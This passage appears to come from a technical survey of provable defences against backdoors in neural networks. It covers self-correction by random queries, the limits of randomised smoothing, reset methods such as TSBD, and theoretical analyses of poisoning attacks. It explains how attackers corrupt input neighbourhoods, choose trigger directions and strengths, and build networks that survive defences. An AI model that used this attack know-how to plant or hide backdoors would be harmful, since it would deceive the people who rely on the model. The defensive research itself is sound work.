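where each P(·) stands for one call to the program. For x = 37, y = 85 and u = 50, the inner calls should give 87 and 35, and the outer call 22, which is also 37 + 85 modulo 100. All three calls are right about 61% of the time. If n is large, repeating this with 501 different values of u and taking the most common answer gives an error less than once in a million. The user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

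This version works only because the errors are random. The outer call always adds two numbers whose sum is 22, whatever u is. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs have that sum, so an attacker can make the final answer wrong every time by corrupting just those pairs, which are 1% of all additions.

For a function such as f(x) = 7x modulo n, the defender can reliably recover f(x) even if an attacker chooses which 15% of the model's answers to corrupt. The defender draws a random u, asks the model for f(x + u) and f(u), and subtracts the second from the first. Each query on its own is uniformly random, whatever x is, so it hits a corrupted answer with probability 15%. A single attempt is therefore wrong at most 30% of the time, and a majority vote over repeated attempts is reliable. Corrupting the answer at x itself doesn't prevent this, because the defender almost never asks for it.

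### Why nearby queries are not enough

Randomised smoothing, a well-known defence against adversarial examples, also runs the model on altered inputs and combines the outputs, but it stays close to the original input x. It adds small random noise to x many times and returns the most common prediction. This works when the model classifies most inputs near x correctly, as it often does when someone has changed an ordinary image just enough to cross a decision boundary.

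A backdoor attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of x while hardly changing the model's measured accuracy, because that neighbourhood contains a tiny share of all inputs. BadNets does this without any special effort, because its white square is still visible after a little noise, and the model would give most of the noisy copies the attacker's label. Goldwasser and colleagues add that an attacker can defeat smoothing by poisoning the training data alone. Self-correction avoids the problem because each query, taken separately, looks like an ordinary random input, and an accurate model must be right on most of those.

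### Three kinds of task

Self-correction needs a rule that links the correct answer at an input x to the correct answers at other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for three such rules, assuming in each case that the inputs are uniformly distributed. Here n is the number of input values.

| Correct labels are close to | What the supplied model must satisfy | Cost compared with learning afresh | What the defence guarantees |
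|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function | Mean squared error at most (τ/6)² | Polynomial time where learning probably takes longer | Nearly the same distribution of models for every supplied model |
| A linear function | Error usually below δ/20n | No new labelled data, where learning needs about n examples | Every answer within δ of a fixed reference |
| A polynomial of degree d | Error usually below δ divided by about (nd²)^d | No new labelled data, where learning needs a number of examples that grows like a power of n | Every answer within δ of a fixed reference |

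The Fourier result gives the strongest guarantee. Its inputs are strings of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of products of the inputs:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x)

where S runs over all sets of positions, χ_S(x) is the product of the inputs at those positions, and f̂(S) is a coefficient. A function is τ-heavy if none of its coefficients lies strictly between 0 and τ in size. The majority vote of three inputs is an example:

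½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

Its four coefficients all have size ½, so τ is ½, however many irrelevant inputs there are besides.

The defence queries the supplied model and uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard tool from cryptography, to list the sets S with large coefficients. It then discards the model and estimates those coefficients from fresh clean examples. A backdoor that reverses the majority vote on one input in a thousand changes each coefficient by at most 0.002, so the same four sets still have large coefficients. Only the list passes from the supplied model to the new one, and with overwhelming probability it is the same for every sufficiently accurate model. For the majority vote, the theorem requires the supplied model to be right about 99.8% of the time.

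Starting from the supplied model can take much less computation than learning a clean one from scratch. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn a function from random examples when the correct label depends on only log n of the n inputs. Given an accurate model of such a function, the defence produces a clean one in polynomial time, whatever backdoor the original may contain. The same is true of decision trees of depth log n.

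For linear functions whose inputs fill a bounded region, Goldwasser and colleagues estimate the value at x by querying the model at two other points on a straight line through x, chosen so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. They extrapolate from the two answers to a value at x, repeat this with other pairs, and take the median. The more obvious method, adding the model's values at u and x − u, can fail because x − u may lie outside the region, where the model's answers are worthless.

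In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies near its edge, so the two points tend to be far from x and at nearly the same distance from it. Suppose they lie 0.9 and 1.0 away from x and have values of 10.9 and 11.0. The line through them gives 10 at x, but an error of 0.01 in each value can shift this result by 0.19. In general, the error grows in proportion to n. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values, getting an answer within 1 of the reference would require a model that is usually accurate to within 0.000016.

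An attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that tolerance. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, an improved method uses some labelled examples to measure and subtract the attacker's bias. The average answer is then exactly right, and the error grows in proportion to n^(9/10) instead of n. For CIFAR-10, ignoring constants, that is a factor of about 1,400 instead of 3,072.

Polynomials of degree d need d + 1 points on a line instead of two, and the errors grow much faster. Any method of estimating the true value at x has some growth of this kind. For example, the polynomials 0 and (1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2) are almost equal over nearly all of the unit ball in high dimensions, but they differ by 1 at its centre. A model that outputs 0 everywhere is accurate for both, so we can't tell from it which value is correct at the centre.

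### Why no method works for all data

All these results depend on knowing something about the task. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, without such knowledge, a defence that only queries the supplied model cannot use fewer resources than learning from scratch. A defence that worked for every data distribution would also have to work when the supplied model gives the correct label for every input. In that case, the defence is a learning algorithm that can query the correct label of any input.

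Feldman published a theorem in 2009 showing that such questions don't help a learner that must work for every distribution. The learner can draw a random sample large enough that every candidate rule has about the same error on the sample as on the full data. It can then treat the sample as the whole population and answer all its own questions, because it already has the label of every point in the sample. The supplied model therefore reduces the number of examples needed by at most a modest factor.

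The argument fails for a defence that works only on uniformly distributed inputs, because a finite sample is a set of isolated points, not a uniform distribution. It therefore does not rule out the positive results. For example, cryptographers believe that learning parity functions (single products χ_S) from noisy random examples is infeasible, but Goldreich and Levin's algorithm finds them easily with queries.

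Uniform inputs alone are not enough. If each input's label were set by a separate coin toss, the label of one input would carry no information about the label of another, and a defence that used k examples and q queries would do no better than a learner with a number of examples proportional to k + q. The labels of photographs lie somewhere between coin tosses and linear functions. They follow some pattern, or networks could not learn them, but nobody has found a rule that gives the label of one photograph from the labels of randomly chosen others.

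Goldwasser and colleagues prove lower bounds only for defences that query the model, whereas a reset defence also reads the model's weights. They leave open whether reading the weights of a suitable class of networks would make self-correction possible for more tasks.

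## What a proof for reset methods would have to show

A reset defence such as TSBD keeps most of the supplied weights, so the guarantees that come from discarding them don't apply to it. A proof that it works would have to establish six things:

1. Scope: the theorem names a class A of attacks and a class T of triggers.
2. Selection: the ranking puts every neuron that matters to the backdoor into the reset set.
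3. Residue: after the reset, no trigger in T can change the network's scores by much.
4. Repair: fine-tuning does not bring the backdoor back.
5. Accuracy: the repaired model still classifies ordinary images well.
6. Adaptation: all of this holds when the attacker knows the defence.

| Step | What would be enough | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Definitions that include common attacks and exclude triggers that change what a picture shows | Nothing can refute a definition, but it is useless if clean networks also fail against T |
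| Selection | A proof that every important backdoor neuron scores above the cut-off | One network from A with an important backdoor neuron below the cut-off |
| Residue | An upper limit on the effect of every trigger in T, calculated from the weights | One trigger in T with a larger effect |
| Repair | A limit on how much fine-tuning can increase that effect | A larger increase during fine-tuning |
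| Accuracy | High accuracy and wide margins on clean images not used in the repair | A reset that removes the backdoor only by ruining recognition |
| Adaptation | Proofs of the other steps for every model the attacker could supply | One model built to survive the defence |

### A conditional theorem

Residue, repair and accuracy fit together in a short theorem. Let s_i(x; θ) be the score that a network with weights θ gives to class i. The effect of a trigger π on an input x is the largest change it causes in the gap between any two scores:

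e_π(x; θ) = max over i, j of | [ s_i(π(x); θ) − s_j(π(x); θ) ] − [ s_i(x; θ) − s_j(x; θ) ] |

Let θ_r be the weights just after the reset, θ_g the weights after fine-tuning, and g the repaired model. The margin of g on x is the lead of its highest score over the next highest. Suppose that:

- at θ_r, every trigger in T has an effect of at most β on every ordinary input
- fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance of at most R
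- over that distance, the effect changes by at most L for each unit that the weights move
- the margin of g exceeds β + LR on at least a fraction 1 − η of ordinary inputs.

Then, for every trigger π in T,

Pr( g(π(x)) ≠ g(x) ) ≤ η.

This holds because every trigger in T has an effect of at most β + LR on the repaired model. If an input's margin is larger than that, the predicted class leads every other class by more than the trigger can reduce the lead, so the prediction stays the same. The prediction can change only for the remaining inputs, which are at most a fraction η. These inputs are the same for every trigger, so the result holds even if the attacker picks a trigger from T after seeing the repaired model.

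For example, let β = 0.7 and LR = 0.9, and suppose that 97% of inputs have a margin of 2 or more. Since 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 is less than 2, no trigger in T changes the prediction on more than 3% of inputs. If fine-tuning moves the weights twice as far, LR becomes 1.8 and the total is 2.5, so the theorem no longer guarantees that a trigger fails on an input with a margin of 2, although it may still fail.

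The theorem holds regardless of how the defender chose the neurons, as long as β is small. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, so the defender has to test that separately.

### Which quantities need the trigger

The defender can measure R by comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning, and can estimate from held-out clean images how often the margin exceeds any chosen value. But β and L describe the network's response to triggers the defender has never seen, so the defender has to use the weights to calculate upper limits on them that hold for all of T. For deep networks, the obvious limits are far too large. The defender can't check selection either, because identifying the neurons that matter to the backdoor requires the trigger.

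Small weight changes can also add up to a large R. If fine-tuning moves each of ResNet-18's 11 million weights by 0.001, R is 0.001 × √11,000,000, or about 3.3. With β = 0.7 and a margin of 2, L then has to be below 0.39. In the earlier toy network, where the defender set the incoming weight u to zero but left the outgoing weight v at 5, increasing u by 1 raises the trigger's effect by 5, so L is at least 5.

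Multiplying L by R assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights entirely in the most harmful direction. A tighter analysis would follow the direction it really takes. In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximation, one training step on a clean image x_i changes the trigger's effect on a single output by

γ r_i [ k(x_i, π(x)) − k(x_i, x) ]

where γ is the learning rate, r_i is the error on x_i, and k is the kernel. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the effect alone if it changes the outputs for an image and for its triggered version equally. This is hard to reconcile with selection, because clean unlearning finds backdoor neurons only if clean images affect them. The two requirements don't contradict each other, since the reset also changes the kernel, but a proof would have to show that it changes the kernel enough.

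A defender who already has the repaired network can bound the trigger's effect at θ_g directly, so β, L and R matter mainly for proving that a method will work before anyone runs it.

### Choosing the attacks and triggers

A theorem has to specify which attacks it covers, because no current defence handles all of them. Zhang and colleagues compared 12 defences against 14 attacks, and every defence failed against at least one. The definition of A should include the training recipe, the poisoning rate and the trigger strength as well as the attack's name. Xu and colleagues used BackdoorBench's own versions of fine-tuning, NAD and fine-pruning against a second attack from the same software, and none removed the backdoor for any of eight random seeds.

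*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) offers a natural definition of T. Let h* be the function that gives every input its correct label. T then contains only triggers π that leave the correct label unchanged, so that h*(π(x)) = h*(x). But nobody can write down h* for photographs. The definition also admits the tiny perturbations that fool clean networks, so a theorem that uses it would still need the comparison with a never-poisoned twin.

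Statistical theory gives some idea of which triggers are most dangerous. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) analyzes an attacker who adds the same vector to a fixed share of the training inputs and relabels them. If each class follows a normal distribution, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction in which clean data vary least. To succeed with n training examples, the trigger's length must be of the order of √(ln n), so it needs to be only about 19% longer for 5 million examples than for 50,000.

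If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, even the faintest trigger in that direction succeeds once the dataset is large enough. In pictures of handwritten digits, for instance, the corner pixels are nearly always black, so a slightly grey corner comes close to this case. ("Success" here means that the poisoned model's error on triggered inputs stays within a constant factor of a clean model's ordinary error, and this factor may be large.)

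Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, find the same best direction for linear models when the number of input values is comparable with the number of training examples. They also show that the strongest training trigger is not the most dangerous one. They fixed the trigger used at test time and varied the strength α of the trigger in the training data. For squared loss, the model's response to the trigger direction is approximately

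aα / (b + cα²)

where a, b and c are positive constants. The response peaks at α = √(b/c), and at three times that strength it is 40% lower. Very strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy to fit that they hardly influence the weights. The attack success rate (ASR) rose and fell in the same way in a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. A theorem or benchmark that covers only conspicuous training triggers could therefore miss the worst ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that longer triggers help the attacker, but they use the same trigger in training and testing.

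### Selection in models small enough to solve

Choosing which neurons to reset is hardest when the backdoor uses a direction that is absent from the clean data. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can install a backdoor in a linear classifier. In general, the example's vector may have to be longer when there are more clean data. But if it is perpendicular to all the clean data, their condition for one standard training method requires only a length above 1/√C, where C is a setting of the training program. The poisoned classifier then gives clean inputs exactly the same scores as a classifier trained without the poisoned example.

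Clean unlearning can't find a backdoor in a linear classifier if the trigger is perpendicular to every clean image. Each gradient step adds multiples of clean images to the weights, so the weights don't change in any direction perpendicular to all of those images. For example, if the trigger is a pixel that is black in every clean image, the weight for that pixel doesn't change, so it ranks last by amount of change.

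The same small model has a repair that provably works. Let w be the list of weights, and let Pw be what remains after deleting the part of w that is perpendicular to every clean image. Then, for any clean image x and any trigger δ perpendicular to the clean images,

Pw · (x + δ) = Pw · x = w · x.

The clean scores stay the same and the trigger has no effect, whatever weights the attacker supplied. For this narrow class T, all six steps hold and the model needs no fine-tuning.

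The repair doesn't transfer easily to photographs. The defender's 2,500 CIFAR-10 images span at most 2,500 of the 3,072 input dimensions. New images also vary in the remaining dimensions, so deleting the part of w that lies in those dimensions would change their scores. An attacker could also choose a direction in which clean images vary slightly. The defender would then have to give up some accuracy or leave part of the backdoor in place.

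A linear classifier has no hidden neuron that could become a trigger detector. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, add one with a squared response:

f(x) = w · x + (q/2)(u · x)² + c

The analysis again assumes normally distributed classes, lets the attacker shift and relabel a fraction p of one class, and solves for w, q and c exactly. With clean data q is zero, but poisoned data moves it away from zero and turns the squared term into a trigger detector. If A is the trigger's strength relative to the natural variation of the data, the detector's effect on triggered inputs grows as pA⁴, while the effect of the linear weights grows only as pA². The analysis also assumes that u already points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. When u was also trained by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum.

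A reset is effective in this model. For small p, the detector contributes A²/2 times as much to the attack as the linear weights do. With A = 5, this ratio is 12.5, so setting q to zero removes about 93% of the attack's effect. It also gives q the value it would have in a clean model.

But fine-tuning alone would do even better, because with u fixed, the loss has a single minimum. Training on enough clean data therefore leads to the clean weights from any starting point, with or without a reset. So the model explains how poisoning can create a backdoor neuron, but not why fine-tuning so often fails to remove one from a real network. A model that explained this failure would need neurons that can stay inactive on clean images, and many different sets of weights that fit the clean data equally well.

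The model also shows a weakness in proofs that use the NTK, which holds a network's features fixed. An attacker who poisons a hundred times fewer examples needs a trigger ten times stronger if the features are fixed, but only about 3.2 times stronger if the network can learn features. In a test on handwritten digits with 1% poisoning, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time with the squared term and 15% without it. An NTK bound on how quickly a repaired network relearns its backdoor could therefore be much too optimistic.

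Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, study a two-layer convolutional network, which is closer to the networks that people repair. Peinemann and colleagues describe the paper's data as random patches drawn from a normal distribution. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) gives bounds for attacks that leave the training labels correct. Both papers analyse how poisoning succeeds, so a removal proof would have to continue the analysis through a reset and a second round of training on clean data.

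### Backdoors without neurons of their own

Even with a perfect ranking, selecting neurons to reset can conflict with preserving accuracy. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tests an attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through pulses over time. The attacker alters some training samples but leaves their labels correct. The study pruned the least active neurons until clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points. The attack success rate didn't change in three of the settings, and it fell by at most 28 points in the others.

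According to the paper, the network learned the trigger with neurons that also process ordinary inputs. The test is direct evidence only against ranking neurons by how little they activate, and it left out the fine-tuning that normally follows pruning. But if this explanation is right, a better ranking would not solve the problem, because the same neurons serve both functions.

Dunnett and colleagues note that the premise behind pruning, that specific components cause the backdoor, rests on empirical evidence. Their method allows most components to serve both the clean task and the backdoor. A theorem could allow this too, but would need to limit how much of the clean margin those shared components supply.

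### Whether the network has room for a backdoor

One way to prove that the repair step works would be to show that the network can no longer hold a backdoor. Manoj and Blum measure the room for a backdoor with a quantity they call memorisation capacity. Let H be the set of all classifiers that the learner could produce. The capacity counts separate sets of inputs that never occur in ordinary data. It is the largest number of such sets that classifiers in H can label in every possible combination while still labelling ordinary data correctly.

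Suppose the inputs are points on a line and the correct label switches once. If classifiers in H can switch up to five times, four switches are left over. Each isolated exception uses two, so the capacity is at least 2. For linear classifiers with d input values, the capacity is at least d − s when the real data fill only s dimensions. The capacity is zero for some linear classifiers whose data fill a convex region.

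Manoj and Blum prove that poisoning can install a backdoor if and only if the triggers in T produce at least one set that the learner can memorise in this way. The theorem assumes that the learner finds a classifier that fits all its training data. The poisoned examples can be a tiny share of the training set, because the number needed depends on the complexity of H and not on the amount of clean data.

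If a defence permanently reduced this capacity to zero, later training could not reinstall such a backdoor. TSBD doesn't do this, because the weights it sets to zero can change again during fine-tuning, so the network can represent the same functions as before. Pruning that keeps the weights at zero shrinks H, but Manoj and Blum calculate the capacity only for classes much simpler than image networks.

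Even zero capacity would, by definition, rule out a backdoor only in a network that labels practically all ordinary data correctly. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Lin and colleagues, the repaired networks misclassified about 8% of clean images. A network allowed that many mistakes could have room for a backdoor even if a perfectly accurate one doesn't.

A limit on the size of the weights may be more practical. In an example from Manoj and Blum, a linear classifier has to give every clean input a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero, and its weight vector can be at most 1/m long. A trigger of length m or less then changes the score by at most 1. Fitting a poisoned example requires a change of at least 2, from 1 or more to −1 or less, so the classifier can't fit both the clean and the poisoned examples, however long it trains. In a deep network, the corresponding limits again multiply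 across layers.

Manoj and Blum also show that, under their assumptions, learning a classifier that resists every trigger in T is nearly equivalent to filtering enough poisoned examples out of the training set. No similar equivalence between removing a backdoor and finding its neurons could hold for every repair of a trained network, because resetting the whole network removes the backdoor without finding them.

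### What kind of theorem to aim for

One view is that theorems about small models are useful because they can guide the design of defences. In the linear model above, a ranking by clean unlearning ignores unused directions, which suggests deleting those directions instead. There is some reason to trust such models, since Flynn and colleagues found that the best trigger direction and the peak in trigger strength both reappeared in ResNet-18. Researchers can also use small models to answer quantitative questions that worst-case theorems leave open. For example, Seddik and Seddik point out that the proofs that undetectable backdoors exist don't show how the fraction of data an attacker must poison depends on the strength of the trigger.

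The opposing view is that a guarantee is worth having only if it holds for any architecture, because the attacker can read the theorem too. If the theorem assumes that the weights of backdoor neurons change a lot during clean unlearning, the attacker can build a network in which they don't. Lin and colleagues' main tests of TSBD used eight existing attacks, none designed to evade it. Ranking neurons also can't find backdoors that are undetectable in the weights, so defending against those would require something like canonicalisation.

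The weakness of this second view is that known methods with guarantees that strong either discard nearly everything the supplied model has learned or apply only to tasks with a simple mathematical structure. A theorem limited to attackers who can only poison training data would still be useful.

The two views are easier to reconcile if the defender can check a theorem's conditions on the finished network. The conditional theorem allows this if the defender replaces β + LR with a limit on the trigger's effect calculated from the repaired weights. An attacker could then make the check fail, forcing the defender to reset more neurons or reject the model, but could not get a trigger from T past the check. A condition such as "the attacker poisoned at least 5% of the training data" offers no such protection, because the defender cannot verify it from the weights. Researchers could use small models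 to learn how to train and repair networks so that the calculated limit is small enough to pass.
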